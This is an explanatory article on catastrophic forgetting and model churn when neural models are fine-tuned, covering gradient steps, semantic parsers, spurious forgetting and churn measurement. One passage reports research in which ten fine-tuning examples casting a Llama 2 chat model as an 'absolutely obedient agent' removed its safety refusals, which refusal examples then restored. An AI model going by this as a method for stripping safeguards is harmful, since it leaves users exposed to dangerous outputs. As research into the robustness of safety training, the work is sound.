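# Catastrophic forgetting and model churn when neural models are fine-tuned on new domains

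## Fine-tuning a trained model on a new domain

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to give a general model a speciality, such as legal text or the Welsh language, or to add a feature to a product that people already use. It costs far less than training a new model from nothing, and the model usually gets better at whatever the new data contains. But a fine-tuned model can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Its answers to individual inputs can also change while its average score stays the same, which is usually called model churn.

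Both problems come out of the way a neural network learns, so a few definitions have to come first.

### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. (Strictly, some are "biases", and "parameters" covers both kinds.) The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training searches for good values for the weights. It requires a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers as a single number, and a procedure for changing the weights to reduce that number.

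The standard procedure for fine-tuning is gradient descent. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a single step by hand, using a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive. Its only inputs are the number of positive words in the review (here 3) and the number of negative words (here 2). Both weights and the bias start at zero, so the classifier gives the review a 0.5 probability of being positive. The correct answer is 1, because the review is positive.

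The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it shows how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. For this classifier each slope is the prediction minus the correct answer, times the input:

- weight on positive words: (0.5 − 1) × 3 = −1.5
- weight on negative words: (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1.0
- bias: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way. Its size depends on the learning rate, a number that the developer picks, here 0.1. In symbols, with θ for the weights, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss:

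θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The weights move from zero to 0.15 and 0.10, and the bias to 0.05. With these values the classifier gives the same review a probability of about 0.67, which is closer to the correct label. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot the minimum, and if it is too low, training takes too long. In practice each step uses the average gradient over a batch of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples.

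The weight on negative words should be below zero, but this calculation raised it, so the classifier now treats "awful" as mild evidence that a review is favourable. Jurafsky and Martin expect further training on negative reviews to make the weight negative. The correction has to come from those other reviews. A gradient step lowers the loss on the examples in the batch, and the formula has no term that preserves the model's behaviour on examples outside it.

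Fine-tuning is this same procedure, except that it starts from the trained model's weights instead of zeros or random values and computes the loss on the new dataset. The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook describes the simplest version as continuing training as if the new data came at the end of the original data. Some methods change all the weights, and others change only some of them. The old model is the model before fine-tuning, and the new model is the model after it.

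### Comparing the outputs of two models

Most of these models output a probability for every possible answer. A language model does this for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network first produces a score for each token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The textbook's example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

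The usual loss for such a model is cross-entropy. When there is one correct answer, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training uses the average loss over all the tokens in a text.

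Cross-entropy compares a model with a correct answer. To find out how far a new model has drifted from an old one, researchers need to compare two sets of probabilities, and the common tool for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same possible answers x, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose that for some request an old model gives probability 0.9 to "make a call" and 0.1 to "look up a call", while the new model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero only if the two models gave identical probabilities. The order matters, because swapping the models gives 0.51. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the old model first when using the divergence as a penalty during fine-tuning, so the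 penalty gives the most weight to answers to which the old model gave high probability.

When p puts all its probability on one correct answer, the KL divergence reduces to the cross-entropy above, so distillation is a small change from training on labels. It trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In the example above, a label would record only that "all" came next, whereas a teacher's output would also record that "the" was nearly as likely and "that" was not. Marek and colleagues note that matching the full distribution also gives less noisy gradients than matching single tokens drawn from it. Distillation is often used to copy a strong model into a smaller one, but it can also help preserve old behaviour when the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student.

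### A voice assistant and its eleventh domain

Both problems also arise in a humbler kind of system than today's chatbots, the semantic parser inside a voice assistant. A semantic parser turns a request in ordinary language into a structured command, which, as *XTREME-UP* (2023) puts it in defining the task, a system such as a virtual assistant can execute. Given the request "create alarm for 6h35", the parser should produce

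`[IN create alarm = [SL date time = for 6h35]]`

IN marks an intent, the action the user wants. SL marks a slot, a detail the action needs. Commands can nest. If the user asks to phone Dad on WhatsApp, the contact slot holds a second intent, which looks up the contact by family relation.

A domain is a family of requests with its own vocabulary and labels. *MTOP* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset covering 11 domains, including alarms, calling, music, recipes and weather, with 117 intents and 78 slots in total. The English part has 22,288 requests, about 2,000 of them in the alarm domain. Crowdworkers wrote the requests, two annotators labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. Producing that many examples takes a fair amount of labour for one domain in one language, and a company that wants to launch a new feature soon may have far fewer.

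*Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation* (Pasupat, Zhang and Guu, 2021) uses MTOP to simulate adding an eleventh domain to an assistant that already handles ten, with about 100 labelled examples of the new domain. The paper treats five domains in turn as the new one and averages the results. The baseline parser is a version of T5, a general text model from Google, fine-tuned to output parses. The score is exact-match accuracy, which requires the whole parse to be right.

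| Training data for the T5 parser | Accuracy on the new domain | Accuracy on the ten old domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten old domains only | 5.65% | 82.73% |
| Ten old domains plus 100 new examples | 70.70% | 82.73% |
| Full data for all eleven domains | 87.63% | 82.83% |

A hundred examples help the parser a lot, and when it trains on old and new data together, its performance on the old domains does not drop. But retraining on everything takes time and computing power, which Pasupat and colleagues thought unwieldy for a team that makes many quick changes. It also requires having the old data and permission to use it. Practitioners in industry still tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), partly because even continued training on old and new data together often gives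 unsatisfactory results.

An alternative that requires less training is to fine-tune the existing parser on the 100 new examples alone. Pasupat and colleagues tried this with alarms as the new domain. Accuracy on alarm requests rose as training went on, but accuracy on the other ten domains eventually fell. Mixing the old training data back in stopped the decline, but a team that no longer has that data can't do this.

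Pasupat and colleagues named two problems that make fine-tuning an awkward way to add a domain. They described catastrophic forgetting as the inability to preserve previous knowledge, and model churn as the instability of a model's predictions on individual examples after fine-tuning. Churn can occur even when average accuracy stays the same. For example, a parser might get 830 of 1,000 test requests right both before and after fine-tuning, yet 40 requests that used to work could now fail while 40 others that used to fail now work. A user whose daily request for a playlist now returns a weather report would be worse off despite the unchanged average. The accuracy figures that Pasupat and colleagues reported can reveal forgetting, but not churn of this kind.

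They cited two kinds of remedy for catastrophic forgetting. One constrains the distance between the new model and the old one, and the other uses a generator, learned jointly with the model, to produce past examples for it to train on again. To make updates more robust, they also cited a method that identifies conflicting data, meaning old training examples whose labels are outdated by an intended change. Their own parser looks up similar labelled examples when a request comes in, so developers can add a domain without changing the weights.

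### Repeated fine-tuning in the language models of 2026

The parsers in these experiments are old for the field, but developers now fine-tune models more often than they did then. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes four stages in training a large language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which one is preferred, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's weights. Training on instructions is fine-tuning in the plain sense used here, while the last two stages replace the simple cross-entropy loss with objectives based on preferences or rewards.

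Other people may then fine-tune the finished model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes one case. Jupiter-N began as Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had already been through post-training. Drayson trained it further for Welsh, British cultural norms and work in a computer terminal. Starting from scratch was hardly an option, since, as he notes, training the Llama 3.1 family took 39.3 million hours on high-end graphics processors. To guard against forgetting, he mixed some of Nemotron's original training data and text generated by Nemotron into the new material. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions in Welsh rose from 54% to 72%, though the set had only 50 questions, so the gain was nine more correct answers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, where forgetting might have lowered the score, went from 93.56% to 94.01%.

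Developers also have a harder time listing what a language model might lose. They can test the voice assistant on all ten of its old domains. Marek and colleagues note that forgetting in language models can affect robustness, reasoning and even safety behaviour, as well as accuracy on particular tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on medical notes may not think to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

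The obvious remedy for forgetting is to train on the old data along with the new, but the old data is often unavailable. Drayson could use original data because Nvidia had, unusually, published it, and he chose the model partly for its openness. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) treats pretraining data as rarely available for modern language models, and Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, also assume that the original data is often inaccessible. These assumptions come from researchers who build methods for that situation, and they don't measure how many models it affects. Marek and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They wanted to test whether the model's own pretraining data would prevent forgetting, but that data was not public. They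 used the data of a different model, OLMo 3, instead, and compared it with text that the Llama model generated itself.

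## Catastrophic forgetting: what is lost and why

Forgetting is a fall in performance on an old task caused by training on new data. Developers measure it by running the same test of the old task before and after the training and subtracting the second score from the first. A parser that correctly handles 83% of requests in its ten old domains before it is trained on alarm requests, and 60% afterwards, has lost 23 percentage points. Van de Ven and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when it is rapid and drastic, but they don't set a threshold for either.

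This definition concerns only what the model outputs. From a score of zero on an old task, a developer can't tell whether the knowledge is gone from the weights or is still there but no longer reaches the output. Researchers saw signs of this difference as early as 1989 but have only recently begun to explain it.

### The addition experiment

Learning a new task makes many small changes to a network's weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published a test of a network that learned to add, in which the effects of these changes on earlier tasks did not cancel out. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had expected forgetting to be fairly mild in 1986 because, as van de Ven and colleagues recount, they supposed that the effects would mostly cancel out.

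The network described in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Three active units in a row of twelve represented each digit, so 3 and 4 shared two active units. Four more input units indicated the arithmetic operation.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the "twos" facts alone and kept testing it on the ones. By Murre's account, its score fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score fell to 20% within the first five trials, 1% after another five, and zero by the fifteenth. An answer counted as wrong if any output unit was more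 than 0.5 from its target, so the network may have retained more than these scores show.

McCloskey and Cohen called forgetting in neural networks "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than human forgetting. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually, and they could still recall more than half of it after learning the second. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it lost almost the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right.

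Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognition. Further learning did not steadily improve the networks' ability to distinguish trained items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. He tried several variants, including one with memories learned in advance and one with added information about context, but none solved these problems.

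The order of training mattered a great deal. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned all the sums easily when the ones and twos were mixed together, so it had enough capacity for both. Murre varied the order in simulations of a small network that learned to reproduce ten random patterns. When it learned them one at a time, it reproduced them worse than it had before any training. Learning them in two blocks of five also did considerable damage, though less.

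### Stability and plasticity

A network that never changed its weights would never forget, but it couldn't learn either. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity problem. The aim is a system that responds to new input without losing what it learned from earlier input.

French traces catastrophic forgetting to the sharing of weights in a neural network. The same weights take part in many answers, so what the network learns from one example carries over to similar ones, and it can often answer a sum it hasn't seen. A lookup table can't answer a sum that nobody has entered, but it is stable because it stores each answer in its own slot. Adding 2 + 7 = 9 leaves 1 + 7 = 8 unchanged.

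French made an early attempt to reduce the sharing of weights between patterns. His training method left only a few hidden units strongly active for each pattern, so that different patterns would depend on different weights. The networks forgot less, provided that they did not have too many patterns to learn, but later work found that such sparse codes also made networks generalise less well to new examples.

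In another early study, McRae and Hetherington pre-trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, and its later learning no longer caused catastrophic forgetting. French's explanation is that new examples from such a domain resemble ones the network already handles, so they do not disturb it much.

Today's language models get far more pretraining than that, and researchers disagree about how much it protects them from forgetting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) cite studies on both sides in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on eight tasks, one after another, including question answering, code completion and mathematics. Accuracy on a task could fall sharply, occasionally to zero, and then rise again as the model trained on other tasks. Pretraining evidently did not prevent the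 drops, but the rebounds suggest that the model still had the knowledge after at least some of them.

### How a step on new data raises the old loss

The gradient-step formula shows how training on one thing can damage another. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on the old task and g_new the gradient of the loss on the new data. Fine-tuning changes the weights by −η g_new. For a small step, the old loss changes by its slope for each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights:

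L_old(θ − η g_new) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds the results. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses. When they are at right angles, it is zero and the old loss barely changes. When they are opposed, it is negative and the old loss rises. Zheng and colleagues observed opposed gradients in a language model at the start of training on a new task, when performance on the old task fell fastest.

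A model with only two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The weights start at (1, 0). The old example has input (1, 0) and target 1, which the model predicts exactly. The new example has input (1, 1) and target 3, but the model predicts 1.

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the prediction minus the target, times the input. For the new example, this is (1 − 3) × (1, 1) = (−2, −2). One step with η = 0.5 adds 1 to each weight, so the new weights are (2, 1).

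| Weights | Prediction for the old input (target 1) | Prediction for the new input (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before the step | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1), after the step | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 2), an alternative | 1 | 3 |

The new model, with weights (2, 1), fits the new example perfectly but now gets the old one wrong. This error was avoidable, because the weights (1, 2) would have fitted both. Any two weights that add up to 3 give zero loss on the new example. Only the old example could have ruled out (2, 1), and it was not in the training data.

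In this example, the old loss rises from 0 to 0.5, although the formula predicts no change. The prediction is zero because the old model makes no error on the old example, so g_old starts at zero. It is wrong because the formula is accurate only for small steps, and this step is large. A smaller step, η = 0.25, moves the weights to (1.5, 0.5), where the gradient of the old loss is (0.5, 0) and that of the new loss is (−1, −1). Their dot product is −0.5, so the next step will raise the old loss further. Fine-tuning a well-trained model usually starts in much the same way. The gradient of the old loss is close to zero at first, and it comes into conflict with the new gradient once the weights have started to move.

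The harm from a small change in the weights depends on how sharply the old loss curves upwards around the starting point. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change wrecks earlier learning. He argues that catastrophic forgetting would not have been a problem if the old loss had risen gently in every direction.

The amount of damage also depends on how much the old and new inputs have in common. In a linear model like this one, a step on the new example changes the old prediction by −η × (error on the new example) × (dot product of the two inputs). Here the change is −0.5 × (−2) × 1 = 1, which takes the prediction from 1 to 2. If the new input had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been zero and the old prediction would have stayed at 1.

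Overlap also matters in deeper networks, which are nonlinear. Murre analysed Ratcliff's first simulations and attributed nearly all the forgetting to hidden units that were active for both old and new items. He calculated that as few as two shared active units could make a network unlearn a pattern almost completely. Normally about half the hidden units are active for any pattern, so some overlap is almost certain.

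### Knowledge that survives a failed test

McCloskey and Cohen's network had not lost everything, even when it got none of the ones right. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment in 1989 with much the same result, then trained the network on the ones again. Murre reports that it relearned them faster than it learned the threes, which it had never seen. Psychologists call this advantage "savings" and have used it since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in the nineteenth century to detect memories that a person can't recall. French notes that later work showed some catastrophic forgetting is deeper.

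Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can sometimes restore abilities that a language model seemed to have lost, according to *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the weights must still have contained those abilities.

Zheng and colleagues named this "spurious forgetting" and looked for it first in safety training. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that recast it as an "absolutely obedient agent". Its safety score on a standard test, the share of attacks that fail, fell from 100% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score returned to about 99%.

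Ten examples seem unlikely to have rebuilt what safety training had needed perhaps 100,000 examples to teach. But refusing is a fairly simple behaviour, so the model might have learned it afresh. To rule that out, Zheng and colleagues needed to test knowledge that a model could not guess.

One experiment used 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A language model was trained from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned to answer questions about the same people. It was then fine-tuned to answer questions about 20,000 others it had never encountered. Within 150 steps of this second fine-tuning, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

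For the recovery test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The first half doesn't reveal the birthday of anyone in the second, so if the weights had lost the facts, the score would have been close to zero. Instead, it recovered to nearly 100% when they ran the test at the 150-step point, and to 96% at the end of the new training. The recovered scores count only complete answers, while the 10% score requires only the first token to be right, so the comparison doesn't overstate the recovery.

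Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model kept the facts but lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. Their measurements of the weights support this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as training on the old task had, which suggests that they mainly undid that training. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input.

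When the researchers froze the eight layers nearest the input, accuracy on the old task ended at about 40%, compared with 11% without freezing. Their best result from freezing was 44%, with seven layers frozen and training stopped early, once accuracy on the new task had passed 99%. Freezing more layers protected the old task better at first but slowed learning of the new one, another instance of the stability–plasticity trade-off. Mixing in a fifth of the old data worked much better, with 77% accuracy on the old task.

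The fall from nearly 100% to 96% in the recovery test suggests that a few facts were lost, or at least became harder to recover. The invented biographies may also make knowledge look more durable than it usually is. The model was pretrained for 80,000 steps on a narrow set of facts, whereas an obscure fact may appear only a few times in a general language model's training data.

### Facts that return without retraining on them

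In those experiments, the model recovered its knowledge only after seeing some old or similar examples. Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts came back while the model trained only on new ones.

They also trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with 2,000 people in each. They had split the possible answers in half between the groups, so that people in group A had, for example, different employers from people in group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. In one version, the new people's answers came from both halves, and the model's recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily.

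In the other version, the new answers came only from group B's half. Recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall of A partly recovered, although A never appeared in the training data. It then began a slow decline that did not reverse.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a much simpler memory model. Each fact has a key, which stands for the person in question, and an answer. The keys all share a common part, as they would if every question had the same form, and each has a part of its own. A step on a new fact moves the internal state of an old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, by the same arithmetic as in the two-weight example. When the overlap comes mostly from the common part, all the old states move together:

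rate of change of an old state ≈ −α × (average gradient for the new facts)

Here α is the strength of the common part, and the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a fact's internal state. If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, training on each one pushes towards that half. These pushes add up and move group A's states away from their own answers, which lie in the other half. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel.

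Whatever is unique to a single new fact affects that fact's state with a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the common push had 64 times the weight. This is why the collapse happens before the model learns individual facts.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation in language models that rescales each internal state, in this case to a fixed length. As the common part of a state grows, the part that identifies the individual fact has to shrink. Early in training this lowers the loss, because the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shrinkage raises the loss, so gradient descent reverses the common shift for both old and new facts. Because the individual parts of the old facts have hardly changed, the model can then recall many of those facts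 again. In simulations without normalisation, the model never recovered them.

The slow decline at the end has a different cause. Each old fact also drifts slightly in its own direction, and this drift builds up as training continues. Palit and colleagues separated the two effects in the language model trained on biographies by subtracting from its output scores the change shared by all group A facts about the same attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

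They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text, and tracked its recall of 422 facts it already knew. When the new data described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, recall again collapsed, recovered and slowly declined. When the new data paired real products with their manufacturers, recall did not recover. A product's name often gives a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift kept helping the model predict the new answers, and training never reversed it.

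Most of those facts were still in the model. When Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, the model recalled most of the lost facts again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

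This is good evidence that the facts had survived. The explanation of why only some recover during training is less certain, because it rests on a single pretrained model and the invented people differ from the real products in other ways too.

### Hard cases for the definition

Sometimes fine-tuning changes only the form of a model's answers. A parser fine-tuned on a new domain might begin to write "create_alarm" where the old labels have "create alarm". Its exact-match score on alarm requests would drop to zero, although it still identified every intent and slot correctly. A program that needs the exact command would fail, but a test that ignored the underscore would show no forgetting.

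In other cases the developer wants the old behaviour to change. Suppose the correct output for the old input in the two-weight example is now 2 instead of 1. The weights (2, 1) are then right for both examples, and the score on the old test falls because its label is outdated. So a lower score on old examples counts as forgetting only if the developer still wants the old answers.

If a chatbot stops refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning on harmless medical notes, it has forgotten in this sense, because its developer still wants it to refuse them. The safety experiment by Zheng and colleagues differs slightly because its ten examples pushed the model towards obedience. But it suggests that a developer in this position should try training on a few examples of refusals before repeating all the safety training.

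## Model churn: individual predictions that change

A test of forgetting compares two scores. To measure churn, a developer compares two sets of answers, input by input. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), defined the churn between two classifiers as the expected share of inputs on which they disagree:

churn = P( f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x) )

Here f_old and f_new are the two models, and x is an input typical of those the system will receive in use. The formula does not include the correct answer, so computing it requires no labeled data. A developer can run the old and new parsers on last week's requests and count how many outputs differ.

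A changed answer may be a win, where the new model corrects a mistake, or a loss, where it makes a new one. If there are more than two possible answers, it may also replace one wrong answer with another. So, as shares of all inputs:

change in accuracy = wins − losses

churn = wins + losses + changes from one wrong answer to another

Cormier and colleagues give the example of a model with 90% accuracy whose replacement has 91%. At best, the new model gets the same 90% of inputs right and corrects mistakes on another 1%, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects all of the old model's mistakes, which were on 10% of inputs, but makes new ones on 9%. Churn is then 19% for the same gain in accuracy. Two models can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates, here 10% and 9%.

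Cormier and colleagues call wins and losses that cancel out "unnecessary churn". In the worst case, this makes up 18 of the 19 percentage points of churn, and the remaining point accounts for the higher accuracy. This is only a way of counting changes, and it doesn't mean that the team could have found a model with only 1% churn. Other changes are necessary because the old label is out of date.

### Churn with and without forgetting

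Suppose that an update to a voice assistant could produce either of two new models, A or B.

| Request | Correct intent | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will it rain today?" | get weather | get weather | get weather | get weather |
| "Play some jazz" | play music | play music | get recipe | create alarm |
| "Ring my sister" | make call | make call | make call | create alarm |
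| "Next song" | skip track | play music | skip track | play music |
| "How long do I boil eggs?" | get cooking time | create timer | get recipe | create timer |

Model A gets three of the five requests right, the same number as the old model, so its score shows no forgetting. But three of its five answers differ from the old model's, so churn is 60%. One change is a win (wrong to right), one is a loss (right to wrong), and the answer about eggs changes from one wrong answer to another.

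Model B gets only one request right, so it has forgotten two. An answer that goes from right to wrong has changed, so a fall of two correct answers means at least two answers changed. In general, churn on an old task is at least as large as the fall in accuracy on it. Model B's churn is 40%, less than model A's, although model B is clearly the worse model.

This rule applies to accuracy, not to the loss. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model may still give the same answer.

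Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found churn without forgetting in classifiers for assistant requests, banking queries and news articles. They trained on the old and new data together, and accuracy rose, but the new models got some inputs wrong that the old ones had got right.

### The cost of testing an update

Developers can measure churn without labels, but they need some labels to tell whether the new model is better. Cormier and colleagues recommend labelling only the inputs on which the models disagree, because the others can't show which model is better. They describe running both models on a billion unlabelled inputs and collecting the ones where the answers differ. An ordinary test set may contain too few of these. If an update changes the answers to 0.1% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 will include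 only about 10 of them.

The wins must then outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% significance level, at least 9 of 10 labelled disagreements must be wins, or 59 of 100, or 527 of 1,000. With 1% churn in the example above, every disagreement is a win, so 10 labels are enough. With 19% churn, only 10 in 19 are wins, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that almost 1,000 labels are needed.

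Even with 1,000 labels, the test would detect the improvement only about half the time, because the expected number of wins is 526, right at the threshold. By the same calculation, a 95% chance of detecting it requires about 3,900 labels.

### Harm to users and to other software

Schumann and colleagues point out that users notice better average accuracy only over time, but notice at once when a familiar request stops working. Liu, P.V.S and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stability with Continuous Data Updates*, argue that even a consistent mistake is preferable to unexpected behaviour. Users can learn to rephrase a request that always fails. Churn can do more serious harm in lending. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, note that an updated model may refuse a loan to an applicant the old model would have approved, even if the new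 model is more accurate on average.

Other software may also depend on a model's outputs. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, describes a hypothetical security system that raises an alert when a model gives a web address a probability above 0.9 of being malicious, or above 0.5 if the address is on a blacklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the system will raise more alerts even though its rules haven't changed, and someone will have to adjust the thresholds.

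Liu and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant in which one model identifies the intent and another fills in the slots. After a data update, the intent model's accuracy rose from 97.57% to 97.71%, but the accuracy of the whole system fell from 69.14% to 69.11%. The intent model had improved on searches for creative works, where the slot model often fails anyway, but had got worse on requests about film screenings, where the slot model usually succeeds.

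So a better component can make a worse system, but this drop is far too small to prove much, at about a fifth of one request in a test set of 700. The published system figures match the product of the two models' accuracies in each category. They are not counts of requests that the combined system handled correctly, so the drop can be less than one request.

### Randomness in training

Churn can occur even if nobody changes the data or the code. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier several times on the same small photographs. Its accuracy was between 91.5% and 91.8% in all the settings below.

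| What the training runs had in common | Processor | Churn between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | CPU | 7.96% |
| Data and the order of the examples | CPU | 7.87% |
| Data and the initial weights | CPU | 5.74% |
| Data, order and initial weights | CPU | 0% |
| Data, order and initial weights | GPU | 3.7% |

Fixing the order of the examples made little difference unless the initial weights were also the same. The last row shows the effect of hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) can add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. In these experiments the weights diverged within 100 steps.

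Churn was higher on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Two training runs of a classifier with 76% accuracy disagreed on about 15% of the images. They disagreed more often on images that the classifier got wrong, but they still disagreed on about 6% of those it got right.

Fine-tuning removes some of this randomness, but not all of it, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy was 85% and varied by about 0.2 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the runs disagreed on 21%. Disagreement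 reached 32% on another task, but accuracy there varied by nearly 13 points, so some runs were worse than others.

### Changes to the training data

Small changes to the training data can change many of a model's predictions. Liu and colleagues made ten copies of a training set, removed a different 1% of the examples from each, and trained a model on each copy with the same random seed. They did this with five network designs. On consumer complaints, two such models disagreed on about 9% of test examples on average, and on a much smaller set of customer feedback they disagreed on about 20%. Some of this churn may come from the order of the examples or from the hardware, since a fixed seed does not fully control either.

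Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated small and large updates to neural networks that classified census, credit and mortgage records. Churn was between 0.7% and 2.9% when they compared a model trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it, and between 4.2% and 5.8% when the first model was trained on half the data.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Small random differences can have these effects because the training data rarely determines a single best model. In the two-weight example, the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) fit the new example equally well but give different predictions for the old input. The starting weights determine which of the many solutions training reaches.

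*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of several models that perform almost equally well on a problem but give conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 data points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative. A linear classifier separates the points with one straight line, so it can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers reach this maximum of 75%, each with a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, which is the highest churn possible between two models with 25% error. Each point is misclassified by one of the four, so the choice of model can affect all 100 predictions.

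They found the same problem in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from the best model's for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% margin was chosen.

Multiplicity can help a team anticipate churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained the first model repeatedly with random variations and noted which test inputs received conflicting predictions. These inputs made up about 2% to 5% of the test set but included 73% to 85% of those whose predictions changed after the small update. The overlap was smaller after the large update, so the method works best when the data changes little. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) describes the same multiplicity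 in language models fine-tuned to classify rows of a table.

When a model is unsure, a smaller change in its probabilities is enough to change its answer. If it gives two answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, moving 0.03 from the first to the second changes its choice, whereas at 0.9 and 0.1 the shift must be more than 0.4. But low confidence doesn't explain every new error after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open language models on questions, mathematics and code. The old model's confidence explained only part of the new errors, and it explained less as the tasks got harder.

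### Retraining on a different sample

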